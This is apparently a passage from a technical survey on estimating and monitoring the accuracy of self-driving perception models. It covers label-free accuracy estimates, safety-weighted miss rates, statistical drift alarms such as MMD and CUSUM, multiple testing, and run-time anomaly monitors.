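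Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, point out that two detectors with the same training data, architecture and learning procedure may make overlapping errors when conditions change. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, tested a method that uses how often two such models disagree as an estimate of their error rate. On new versions of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the estimated accuracy was off by an average of 6.2 percentage points. On kinds of animals and objects missing from the training data, it was off by 21 to 30 points.

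Using a different kind of sensor reduces the overlap. Darkness impairs a camera but not a lidar, which supplies its own light. But a van that hides a pedestrian from one sensor on the roof usually hides the pedestrian from all of them. A drone can see behind the van, and *Drones as Annotators* (2026) uses aerial views to label recordings from a lidar on the ground. The study also checked labels against a reference vehicle whose size and position the researchers knew accurately, and even the manual labels did not match it perfectly.

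The most direct remedy is to combine automatic labels with a smaller human audit. The operator scores all the data automatically, has people label a random part of it from scratch, and corrects the automatic score by the average difference between the human and automatic results on that part. If the automatic labels hide misses amounting to 0.1% of pedestrians, about 3,800 independent tracks are enough to estimate the correction to within 0.1 percentage points. If they hide 0.6%, as in the second row of the table, the audit needs about 22,900 tracks and saves only a quarter of the labelling. Automatic labels therefore need the least auditing where they are already accurate, and a new kind of road user can eliminate most of the saving in labelling.

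### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The easiest estimates use only the model's output. The simplest, average confidence, takes the mean of the model's confidence scores as an estimate of its accuracy. This works if the scores are calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. But neural networks tend to be overconfident, particularly on unfamiliar inputs.

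Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues introduced in 2022, does not take the scores at face value. It uses labelled validation data from before release to find a threshold t at which the share of low scores equals the known error rate:

share of validation examples with s(x) < t = error rate on the validation examples

Here s(x) is a confidence score for input x, such as the probability of the model's top answer. In service, the method applies the same threshold to unlabelled data:

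estimated error rate = share of new examples with s(x) < t

Suppose a sign classifier misclassifies 50 of 1,000 validation images. The threshold is set at 0.62 because exactly 50 of the 1,000 images score below it. If 9% of the images from one week's driving score below 0.62, the estimated error rate is 9%. The method requires only that the share of images scoring below the threshold stay equal to the share the model gets wrong, even if they are not the same images.

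The best version was off by only 0.8 percentage points on the new versions of ImageNet, compared with 6.0 for average confidence, even after calibration. On kinds of animals and objects missing from training, its error was between 6.6 and 18.3 points. The estimate is therefore least reliable in the equivalent situation for a fleet, when a new type of vehicle appears and the operator most needs an accurate figure.

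Thresholded confidence assumes covariate shift, in which the inputs change but P(y|x) stays the same. Even under covariate shift, the threshold can be wrong. The method cannot detect concept shift, in which P(y|x) changes. For example, if a city creates a bus lane without repainting the road, the model gives the same answers with the same confidence, so the estimated accuracy stays the same while the true accuracy falls.

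Garg and colleagues proved that unlabelled data can determine accuracy only if assumptions about the shift also determine P(y|x), so a better formula cannot remove the need for such assumptions. In one of their examples, the same unlabelled data could result from covariate shift or label shift, but the classifier's error rate would differ between the two. An operator therefore has to learn from some other source which kind of shift occurred.

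Zang and colleagues showed mathematically why average confidence tends to be too optimistic. It measures how far the model's probabilities are from the model's own answers, so a model that is confidently wrong appears accurate. They propose comparing the probabilities with the mix of correct answers in the training data instead. Suppose that 20% of a radar detector's training examples contained a target, and that in new conditions it reports "no target" every time with 97% confidence. Average confidence gives an error rate of 3%. The new method matches the outputs to a mix of 20% targets and 80% background in the way that gives the smallest average mismatch. The mismatch is 0.97 for each target and 0.03 for each background example, so the estimated error rate is 0.2 × 0.97 + 0.8 × 0.03, or about 22%. If 20% of the new examples contain targets, the true error rate is 20%.

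The improvement depends on the mix of answers staying the same. If the detector reported no targets because there were none, the method would still estimate 22%. Zang and colleagues tested the method on radar recordings of a ship and buoys, where it consistently outperformed the existing methods they compared it with. A street outside a school has many pedestrians at 3 p.m. and few at midnight, so a driving fleet would need a separate reference mix for each setting.

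A single accuracy figure can also hide poor performance on a rare class. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) note that models trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. They fit the correction separately for each class and combine several kinds of confidence score. Across 6,572 test settings, this reduced the estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks and by more than half on segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to each pixel. The tests used everyday and medical images, but the lesson applies to a fleet that records far more cars than cyclists.

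### Detectors are harder than classifiers

A classifier gives an answer for every image, but a detector gives confidence scores only for the objects it reports. Averaging those scores can at best estimate the proportion of its detections that are correct, not how many pedestrians it missed.

*Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) estimates a detector's accuracy using two scores computed from the boxes it discards. Many detectors generate a large number of overlapping candidate boxes, then keep only the most confident one in each cluster. The first score is high when many confident candidates surround a confident final box, which usually indicates a real object. The second is high when candidates gather closely around a low-confidence final box, which usually indicates a mistake.

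To convert these scores into accuracy, the researchers took labelled datasets and degraded the images with ten effects, including fog, snow and blur, at five strengths each. They fitted a straight line relating the scores to the known mAP, then used it to predict the mAP of a dataset left out of the fit. They tested four detectors on ten vehicle datasets and nine pedestrian datasets, many of them recorded from cars, and repeated the tests with an older set of image alterations. The table gives the root-mean-square error in mAP points, averaged over the detectors and both sets of alterations.

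| Method | Vehicles | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 9.3 | 6.0 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 9.2 | 6.6 |
| Box stability (compares the boxes before and after a random disturbance to the model) | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Yoo and colleagues' method | 4.6 | 3.6 |

(The paper's text gives 5.0 for vehicles, but its results for the individual detectors average 4.6.)

In these tests, the detectors' true mAP was mostly below 40, so an error of four or five points is considerable. The estimate could reveal that fog had cut a detector's score from 35 to 20, but not that a miss rate had risen from 0.8% to 1%. The error also grew as the degradation became more severe. The method learns from fog, blur and similar effects, so it has no examples of an unfamiliar vehicle or a changed traffic rule. It is better suited to choosing which clips to label first than to replacing the labels. Teams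 also need a statistical test to tell whether a change over time is real, and an onboard check to tell whether to trust a single frame.

### Counting the misses that matter

Even with perfect labels, average precision is a poor measure of safety. To compute it, software gradually lowers the confidence cut-off for accepting detections. At each step it calculates precision, the share of detections that are right, and recall, the share of real objects that the model found. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, so it combines results from many cut-offs, although the car typically uses only one. It also counts every object of a class equally. If 1,000 labelled pedestrians include five who are about to step in front of the car, missing all five lowers recall by only half a percentage point.

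*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading this can be. In one scene, a car approaches an intersection and its detector misses a vehicle coming from the left on a collision course. As the vehicles approach each other, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93, while the paper's own safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04. For each object, the safety score multiplies a factor for how soon a collision or near miss would occur by one for how badly it would probably injure someone. The worst error counts 16 times as much as an ordinary one. The test used simulated sensors whose errors the researchers could control, so it shows how the score behaves but not how often real detectors fail in this way.

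An operator can build a simpler measure from the same idea, the weighted miss rate:

weighted miss rate = total weight of missed objects / total weight of all objects

One possible weight is R / (1 + e^(3(T − 2.5))), where T is the distance to the object divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it, in seconds, and R is the object's relevance to the planned path. The curve comes from Gamerdinger and colleagues and falls from almost 1 at one second to almost 0 at four. Here R is 1 for an object in or entering the path and 0.1 for any other, an invented value that the operator would have to justify. The table applies the weight to a car at 15 metres a second (about 34 mph).

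| Object | Distance | T | R | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian stepping into the path | 25 m | 1.7 s | 1 | 0.92 |
| Van stopped in the lane | 45 m | 3.0 s | 1 | 0.18 |
| Pedestrian standing on the far pavement | 20 m | 1.3 s | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Car parked outside the lane | 60 m | 4.0 s | 0.1 | 0.001 |

A model that misses only the parked car and a model that misses only the first pedestrian both have an ordinary miss rate of 25%. Their weighted miss rates are about 0.1% and 77%, respectively.

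The weighting lets a few objects dominate the result, so the audit has to be larger. The four objects in the table carry about as much statistical information as 1.6 equally weighted ones. A new planner that chooses different paths also changes R, even if perception is the same. The operator should therefore report the unweighted rate as well.

Errors in position also differ in their consequences. If the model places the back of a lorry two metres too close, the car stops early, but if the model places it two metres too far away, the car may hit the lorry. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) rejects a detection if it places the object's nearest surface more than a set margin beyond the real one. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures how much effort the car would need to avoid a collision after each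 error. It separates braking for phantom objects from emergency braking after a missed detection, which a single score would combine.

All these measures are predictions about driving, so they need to be checked against how the car actually drives. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) compares its metric with collision rates in a simulator where the car reacts to what it detects. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) show why such checks are needed in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*. They studied models that plan the car's movements from sensor data, and found that errors measured on recordings were a poor guide to how those models drove in simulation. The correlation was even weaker than earlier studies had reported, though a metric based on the model's uncertainty improved it by more than 13%. An operator can make a similar comparison with its own data by checking whether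 the weeks and places with a high weighted miss rate also have more hard braking and near misses.

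## Setting alarms for drift

A drift alarm compares recent fleet data with data from a reference period and alerts someone when the difference is too large to put down to chance. An operator can set one up in six steps:

1. Choose a reference period in which an audit showed that the model worked well.
2. Choose what to compare, either features of the model's inputs or a proxy for its errors.
3. Split the data by place, light, weather and software version.
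4. Choose a statistical test.
5. Set the threshold according to how many false alarms staff have time to investigate.
6. Name the person who responds, and write down what that person may do.

### What to compare with what

The reference period should include the conditions the alarm will later encounter. Eight weeks of summer driving contain no snow, so every snowy morning would look like drift. The period should also supply as much data as possible. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) compared a collection of 60,000 images with a newer one of 2,031. The test was better at telling them apart when it used all the images than when the larger collection was cut down to match the smaller.

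Features of the inputs give the fastest warning. The usual choice is an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers that the model computes from an image just before it produces its answer. Images that the model treats as similar have similar embeddings. An operator can compute embeddings within hours and without labels, but a change in them doesn't show whether the model makes more mistakes. The audited miss rate does, but it takes a few days longer and requires labelling, so a fleet needs alarms on both.

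Splitting the data stops ordinary variation from looking like drift. Without it, the early dusk of November would set off an alarm every year. Splitting also narrows the search for a cause, since a shift in one city under every software version probably comes from road conditions there and not from an update. Five cities, two kinds of light and four kinds of weather already make 40 slices for each version.

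### A test on embeddings

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a two-sample test, meaning that it asks whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution. It measures how similar the embeddings are within each set and between the sets. Let r₁ to rₙ be the recent embeddings and s₁ to sₘ the reference ones. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) gives the standard estimate:

MMD² = [1 / (n(n − 1))] Σ k(rᵢ, rⱼ) + [1 / (m(m − 1))] Σ k(sᵢ, sⱼ) − [2 / (nm)] Σ k(rᵢ, sⱼ)

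The first two sums leave out pairs in which i = j, because every embedding is identical to itself. The function k, called the kernel, turns the distance between two embeddings into a similarity between 0 and 1:

k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖² / (2σ²))

The bandwidth σ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. A common rule sets σ² to the median squared distance between pairs in the pooled data, so two embeddings the median distance apart have a similarity of about 0.61.

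Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 among today's embeddings, 0.62 among the reference ones and 0.58 between the two sets. Then MMD² is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.58, or 0.06. If nothing had changed, it would be close to zero.

To find out whether 0.06 is large, the operator pools the two sets, splits the pool at random into groups of the original sizes, and computes MMD² again. After 1,000 splits, the operator counts how many gave 0.06 or more. If four did, the p-value is about 0.005. Each split should keep all the images from a drive together. Those images share a street, a sky and a camera, so a test that shuffles them one by one will detect "drift" on almost any day.

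Xu (2025), in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, used MMD to compare 1,000 daytime training images with 1,000 night images from a public driving dataset, after a standard technique had reduced each image to a few numbers. The average p-value over 30 repetitions was 0.03. The shift also reduced detection accuracy. A detector trained on 40,000 daytime images had a mean average precision of 31.8% at night, compared with 45.5% for one trained on an equal mix of day and night images.

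The change from day to night is about as obvious as shifts in driving get, so an average p-value of 0.03 suggests that the test is rather insensitive. Xu also used a generative model to make daytime images look like night ones. Adding these images raised the p-value to 0.15, above the usual cut-off of 0.05, but even with them the detector trained on daytime images reached only 37.9%. Finding no significant shift is therefore poor evidence that the model works.

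The result also depends on the embedding, as *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) points out. If the perception model has never learned to distinguish scooter riders from pedestrians, it may give them nearly the same embeddings, and MMD will miss the arrival of scooters. Using embeddings from a separate, more general vision model reduces that risk. The operator has to recompute the reference whenever it updates the model that supplies the embeddings.

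### A running total of misses

The cumulative sum method (CUSUM) adds up evidence of drift from day to day, whereas a test on one day's data ignores the evidence from earlier days. E. S. Page proposed it in the 1950s for quality control in factories. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) reviews the theory, including a later proof that no method with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case average delay in detecting a change. The proof assumes that the observations are independent and that their probability distributions before and after the change are known.

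CUSUM keeps one number, W, which starts at zero. After each observation X the software updates it:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ln(f₁(Xₙ) / f₀(Xₙ)))

Here f₀(X) is the probability of observation X if nothing has changed, and f₁(X) is its probability after the change that the operator wants to detect. An observation that is more likely after the change raises W, and one that is less likely lowers it. W never falls below zero, so a long run of normal observations cannot hide a later problem. The alarm goes off when W exceeds a threshold b.

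Suppose the audited miss rate is normally 0.8% and the operator wants to know if it rises to 1.2%. Each missed pedestrian track adds ln(0.012 / 0.008), or 0.405, to W. Each detected one adds ln(0.988 / 0.992), or −0.00404. One miss therefore cancels about 100 detections. With 2,000 audited tracks a day, W tends to rise on days with 20 or more misses and fall on days with fewer. On average, there are 16 misses a day at the old rate and 24 at the new one.

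The average number of observations before a false alarm is at least e^b. To make that average at least a million tracks, the operator sets b to ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. At 2,000 tracks a day, a million tracks take 500 days, so the average time before a false alarm is at least 500 days.

The delay depends on how much each track adds to W after the change. On average this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the two distributions are:

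I = 0.012 × 0.405 − 0.988 × 0.00404 ≈ 0.000874

Dividing 13.8 by 0.000874 gives about 15,800 tracks, or 8 days. If labelling takes another three days, the alarm goes off 11 days after the model gets worse. Smaller changes take longer to detect. With the same settings, a rise to 1.6% takes under three days, while a rise to 1.0% takes about six weeks.

The false-alarm guarantee is very conservative here. A closer calculation for these two rates gives a mean of more than a billion tracks between false alarms. A threshold of about 6.4 would be enough for a mean of a million and would cut the detection time to about 6,500 tracks, or a little over three days. But that calculation assumes independent tracks. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) warns that data from automated vehicles can cluster by route and weather and may contain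 correlated failures. One foggy evening can produce a dozen misses. A safer way to pick the threshold is to build thousands of artificial histories by drawing whole days at random from the reference period, run CUSUM on them, and find the value that gives a false-alarm rate the operator can accept.

*KAISEN* (2026), a study of clinical risk models, shows why the operator should fix that rate in advance. In one group of six simulated runs, CUSUM detected the injected drift in four at every threshold tried, but raising the threshold increased the average delay from 1.25 time windows to 5.25. The highest setting produced no false alarms, but the degraded model would have kept scoring patients until the alarm. The study recommends no default threshold and advises calibrating on normal data from the population where the model is used.

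### Two alternatives

The population stability index (PSI) comes from credit scoring and is easier to compute than MMD. The operator sorts one measurement, such as image brightness, into bins and compares the share of data in each:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the reference share in bin i and aᵢ is the recent share. Many companies treat a PSI above 0.2 as drift, regardless of sample size. With ten bins and a large reference set, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9 divided by the number of recent samples. This average is 0.18 for 50 samples and 0.02 for 500, so a fixed threshold of 0.2 is far too low for small batches.

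Conformal martingales work like a series of bets. The software ranks each new example by how unusual it is compared with earlier ones and converts the rank into a p-value. If nothing has changed, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The method starts with a stake of 1 and bets that they won't. Without a change, the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however often the operator checks. CUSUM has no such limit and will give a false alarm if it runs for long enough. However, the martingale's stake can shrink during a long period without change, and it must then recover before the method can signal one.

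*WATCH* (2025) extends the method to test for concept shift, in which the right answer for a given input changes. A second martingale that uses only the inputs helps distinguish concept shift from an extreme shift in the inputs. The main test needs labels, so it would run on audited data.

### What the benchmarks found

In recent benchmarks, the choice of settings mattered as much as the choice of test. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with census data on income. To measure false alarms, Singh drew each day's batch from the same data as the reference, so every alarm was false. To measure detection, Singh gradually raised the ages in the data and left the other 13 features alone. The table shows results for batches of 200, averaged over five runs.

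| Method | Days with a false alarm, out of 30 | Drift days detected, ages up 5 years | Drift days detected, ages up 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov (largest gap between two cumulative distributions) | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| PSI | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| Least-squares density difference | 0.2 | 8% | 74% |
| Adversarial validation (a classifier tries to tell new data from old) | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |
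| MMD | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |

PSI gave a false alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 samples, but none with batches of 300 or more. MMD, with its default settings, missed every shift. It compares all 14 features at once, so the others can mask a change in one, especially if the features have different scales. Image embeddings differ in that a change such as nightfall alters many of their numbers together, but the result is still a good reason to inject known shifts into recorded fleet data before relying on MMD.

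Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested embeddings from aerial photographs, which are closer to driving images. They trained classifiers on one collection and evaluated them on another. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%, and the largest model's from 98.8% to 91.5%. They then applied four tests from each of two software libraries, including MMD, to windows of 16, 32 or 64 images. The tests generally detected the shift more often with larger windows. The Cramér–von Mises test detected it consistently even with 16 images, while a test based on Hellinger distance needed many more. These detection rates cover only shifted windows, so they don't measure how often each test would raise a false alarm.

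*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) is the widest comparison of tests that monitor a model's errors. It compares ten detectors on 16 data streams, using the errors from nine versions of a simple classifier on each stream. A detector scored well if it found the real changes quickly and gave few false alarms. Gradual drift was generally harder to detect than abrupt drift. No method was best on every measure. CUSUM was among the fastest, while ADWIN, which compares older and newer parts of a window of changing length, found the most changes but gave more false alarms.

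A smaller test in the same paper shows how much such rankings depend on the model being monitored. On one gradually changing stream, CUSUM missed 60% of the changes when monitoring one type of classifier and 30% when monitoring another. In the main benchmark, all the detectors used default settings and received the correct label immediately after each prediction, whereas a fleet operator can improve on the settings but has to wait for the labels.

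### More night driving, same model

An alarm on the total miss rate can go off even when the model has not changed. Suppose the model misses 0.5% of pedestrians by day and 2% at night, and 20% of the audited tracks come from night driving. The total miss rate is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 2%, or 0.8%. If the company then extends its evening service and the night share rises to 40%, the total becomes 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 2%, or 1.1%. The CUSUM described above would raise an alarm in about two weeks.

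The fleet's risk has risen, even though the model is as good as before in each condition. The cars now miss 1,100 people in every 100,000 pedestrian encounters, up from 800. If the safety case assumed that a fifth of encounters would be at night, that assumption no longer holds. Retraining might help, but the immediate cause is a scheduling decision, which the company can reverse.

The operator therefore needs both the raw miss rate, which describes the risk of the fleet's current driving, and a standardised rate, which shows whether the model has changed. The standardised rate weights the day and night results by their shares in the reference period. In this example the raw rate rises to 1.1% and the standardised rate stays at 0.8%. CUSUM can work in the same way if the software scores each track against the normal rate for its slice.

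A change in the mix can also hide a real decline from an operator who watches only the total. If the night miss rate rises from 2% to 3% while the night share falls from 20% to 12%, the total stays at 0.8% (0.88 × 0.5% + 0.12 × 3%).

PSI would give no alarm for the longer evening service, even though the shift increases misses by more than a third. With one bin for day and one for night, raising the night share from 20% to 40% gives a PSI of 0.196, just below the usual threshold.

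### Harmless and harmful shift

A shift is harmless if it changes the inputs without making dangerous errors more common. New advertisements on buses may move the embeddings a long way without affecting whether the model detects buses. A harmful shift raises the error rate beyond what the operator can tolerate, but it may barely move the embeddings.

Alarms on error rates can also mislead. *What Changed?* (2026) tried to tune several detectors to give no false alarms on unchanging data, but found no setting that achieved this for two of them. The error-based detectors that could be tuned this way still raised an alarm on a stream in which only the inputs changed. The paper counts this as a mistake because such an alarm implies that someone should retrain the model. For a fleet, the alarm may still be a valid warning even if the diagnosis is wrong, as with the longer evening service.

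Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, design an alarm for harmful shifts rather than all shifts. They call a shift harmful when the model's average error since deployment exceeds its original error by more than a set tolerance. Their method corrects machine labels with a few true ones, like the combined audit described earlier. It raises an alarm only when the lowest plausible average error since deployment exceeds the highest plausible original error by more than the tolerance.

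The experiments used small photographs with gradually increasing noise, with one true label and 15 machine labels at each step. The true average error crossed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, modestly earlier than a method that used only the true labels, which did so at about step 800. A method with no true labels never raised an alarm, which supports keeping a human audit. The experiments allowed a 25% chance of ever giving a false alarm, and allowing a smaller chance would lengthen the delays.

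An average taken since deployment responds slowly to changes in an old fleet. Suppose the miss rate is 0.8% for 200 days and then jumps to 1.2%. With a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points, the average doesn't reach the limit until 67 days after the jump, even if the operator knows each day's rate exactly. Restarting the average each month would reduce this effect. CUSUM largely avoids it because W cannot fall below zero.

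The operator can use an alarm on embeddings to choose which tracks to label. If the embeddings shift when it rains in one city, the operator can focus labelling on tracks recorded in those conditions. At 2,000 tracks a day, labelling the 7,600 needed for a margin of 0.2 percentage points would take about four days. If the miss rate has not risen, the operator can record the shift as harmless and widen the reference to include it. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) notes that when nothing is known about how conditions will change, all such methods can detect a violation but give little assurance about the future.

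### A thousand tests a day

An operator that checks 25 signals on each of 40 slices runs 1,000 tests a day. If each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the operator gets 10 a day on average when nothing has changed. If each took an hour to investigate, they would fill more than one person's working day, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests a day, keeping the chance of any false alarm that day to at most 1% means running each test at a level of 0.001%. This makes real shifts take longer to detect. If a shift moves a slice's daily test result by three standard errors, a one-sided test at the 1% level detects it on 75% of days, so the average wait is 1.3 days. At the 0.001% level, the test detects it on only 10% of days, and the average wait is almost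 10 days. Singh reports that the correction substantially reduced false alarms in the census benchmark, but the detailed results list identical counts with and without it, so that experiment can't be used to estimate the size of the effect.

The correction affects CUSUM less because CUSUM's detection delay grows with the logarithm of the number of tests. With 1,000 CUSUMs that each receive 2,000 observations a day, keeping the same guarantee for the whole set raises the threshold from 13.8 to 20.7 and the detection time in the earlier example from 8 days to 12.

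Lack of data is a bigger problem when monitoring individual slices. If the 2,000 tracks audited each day are spread evenly over 40 slices, each slice gets 50. At the original threshold, detecting the same rise in one slice would take 316 days. The operator could audit fewer, larger slices, or label more tracks from the slices where a miss would be most dangerous.

A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported changes that are false. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, show that this is harder in continuous monitoring than in a single round of tests. Suppose no slice ever changes, and the operator waits for the first alarm. If that alarm is certain to come eventually, every change reported then is false, so the false discovery rate is 100%, however long the average wait between false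 alarms.

They propose dividing the accepted error rate by the expected monitoring time. An operator who expects to monitor for 30 days and accepts a false discovery rate of 10% would set the limit at 0.1 / 30, or about 0.0033 per day. One of their procedures also requires less evidence from each slice when several show evidence of a change together. If ten slices do, each needs only a tenth of the evidence that a single slice would need. This suits a fleet, since snow or a bad software release usually affects many slices at once.

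If the operator only needs to detect a change, not locate it, it can add the CUSUM values of all the slices and set one threshold for the sum. Halme and Koivunen compared more elaborate methods on 100 simulated streams. Some were fastest when the change affected only one stream, and others did better when it affected more streams. The operator may therefore need different alarms for a fault in one car's camera and for the first snow of winter, which affects many cars.

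Requiring several tests to agree can also reduce false alarms. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a system that monitored the servers behind a connected-vehicle service and raised an alarm only when three detectors all signalled drift. After a software update changed the servers' workload, the alarm came about 10 minutes later. This is only one event, and its cause was obvious. Three tests on the same embeddings would often make the same mistake, so agreement between an embedding test and an audit is much stronger evidence.

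### Drift that enters the reference

Some operators compare each day with the previous month, so that the reference follows seasonal changes. Such an alarm can miss slow drift, because the reference drifts too. Suppose the miss rate climbs by 0.002 percentage points a day, from 0.8% to 1.2% over 200 days. The average of the previous 30 days is never more than about 0.03 points below the current rate. With 2,000 audited tracks, a single day's estimate has a standard error of about 0.2 points, so the daily comparison would not detect a gap that small.

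Against a fixed reference of 0.8%, the gap grows to 0.4 points. The CUSUM from the earlier example would raise an alarm after about four months, when the rate had reached almost 1.1%. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses a fixed reference for this reason, though this requires an initial calibration period.

A frozen reference eventually goes out of date, so an operator should keep more than one. Comparison with the previous month helps to detect sudden faults, and comparison with the same month a year earlier helps to separate seasonal change from lasting change. A third reference, from the period that supported the model's approval, should stay fixed until someone approves a replacement based on a new audit. If the software has changed since a reference was recorded, the operator can run the current model on the old recordings to make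 the comparison fair.

After an alarm, the monitor in *What Changed?* uses the data from after the drift as its new reference, so that it doesn't keep reporting the same change. In a fleet, this could also make a miss rate of 1.2% the new baseline without anyone deciding that 1.2% is safe.

### Who responds

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which covers BMW's system for customer cars, describes a dedicated team that monitors minimal-risk manoeuvres, in which a car brings itself to a safe state. If frequent manoeuvres would be a safety concern, the team analyses every one across the fleet around the clock. Responsibility for drift alarms needs to be similarly clear. Hodge and colleagues recommend writing an update strategy before deployment that sets out the immediate action for each alert, how to assess its effect and how to correct the cause.

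An alarm on embeddings might go to a data analyst who has one working day to check for a dirty camera, a new route or a new software version, and who can order extra labels. An alarm on the miss rate should go straight to a safety engineer with the authority to limit where the cars drive during the investigation. If the fix is to change the model, ISO/PAS 8800, a standard for AI safety in road vehicles, requires a new approval before release, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026).

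One change can set off many alarms. Iovine and colleagues distinguish false alarms from repeated alarms, which follow a correct detection of the same change. An operator should group repeated alarms into one case, so that the first snowfall doesn't lead to 40 investigations. The responder should still check the later alarms in the group, because if a camera fault began during the snow, its alarms would be in the same group.

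## Detecting anomalies on the vehicle

Drift alarms compare days or weeks of fleet data, but a car that comes upon a person lying in the road has only seconds to react. It therefore also needs run-time monitors, which are programs that check each frame or short sequence of frames as the car drives. Some look for unusual inputs, some for wrong outputs and some for dangerous situations.

### Unusual, wrong or dangerous

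An unusual input, a wrong output and a dangerous situation can each occur without the other two. A bus painted to look like a whale is an unusual input, but the model may detect it correctly, and nobody is at risk if the bus is standing empty across the street. On a clear day in a familiar kind of street, a model may miss a pedestrian on the far pavement. The output is wrong, but the input is ordinary and the car will pass well clear of the pedestrian. If another driver cuts in and brakes hard on a motorway, the car may be two seconds from a collision even though the perception model places the other vehicle correctly in every frame.

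Hodge and colleagues use "out-of-distribution (OOD) detection" for finding anomalous inputs, uncertain models and unsafe outputs alike, but in its narrower sense the term covers only inputs unlike the training data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) showed on standard image datasets that the best monitor for detecting such inputs is not always the best at catching a model's errors.

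Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, separate three kinds of monitor. One checks whether the system is inside its operational design domain (ODD), another checks whether the input resembles the training data, and a third looks for signs of error in the model's internal features or output. None of them checks whether a collision is likely, which requires information about the planned path and other road users.

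### Scoring how unusual an input is

The simplest OOD score is the model's own confidence. Software flags an image if the model's top answer has a low probability. This takes almost no extra computation, but it shares the weaknesses of the confidence-based accuracy estimates described earlier.

Feature-based scores use a model's internal features, such as the embeddings in the drift tests. A common version works like this:

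1. Run the model on the training images and store the features.
2. Compute the same features for each new image.
3. Measure the distance to, say, the fifth-nearest stored example.
4. Raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold set on normal driving.

*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to single objects. The method estimates how densely the features of correctly detected training objects fill each region of feature space. In service, the software adjusts each detection's confidence according to the density around its features. This gave better-calibrated confidence than standard corrections for a camera detector and a lidar detector, on both ordinary and shifted data. The method improves the scores of reported detections but does not reveal objects the detector missed.

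A third kind of score uses reconstruction error. Engineers train an autoencoder only on images of normal driving. This network compresses each image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. The score is the average squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones. A mattress on the road should score high because the network wasn't trained to rebuild one. But the score may also be high for wet leaves and low for a plain grey box.

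### How well unusual inputs predict errors

Dario and colleagues compared their three kinds of monitor on one task, finding the runway in synthetic images of the view from a landing aircraft. They trained a small detector on 6,410 images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. It was wrong on 20.2% of the test images. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle. The OOD monitor checked four image statistics, including brightness and saturation. The error monitor recorded the range of the detector's internal features during correct detections and rejected images whose features fell outside that range.

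| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Share of rejected outputs that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| OOD | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Error monitor | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% |

Rejecting images at random would have given 20% in the last column, so the ODD and OOD monitors were barely better than chance at detecting errors. All three monitors together caught about half the errors, but they also rejected correct outputs on 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors that interrupt a system this often are not ready for safety-critical use.

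When the test images were degraded with moderate defocus blur, the out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor rejected all of them, although the model was still right on 58%. Under moderate "frosted" blur, the model was wrong on 39% of images, and the monitor caught less than a sixth of those errors. Rejecting every badly blurred image may still be sensible if nobody has shown that the model works on such images, but the operator should count those rejections as precautions, not as detected errors.

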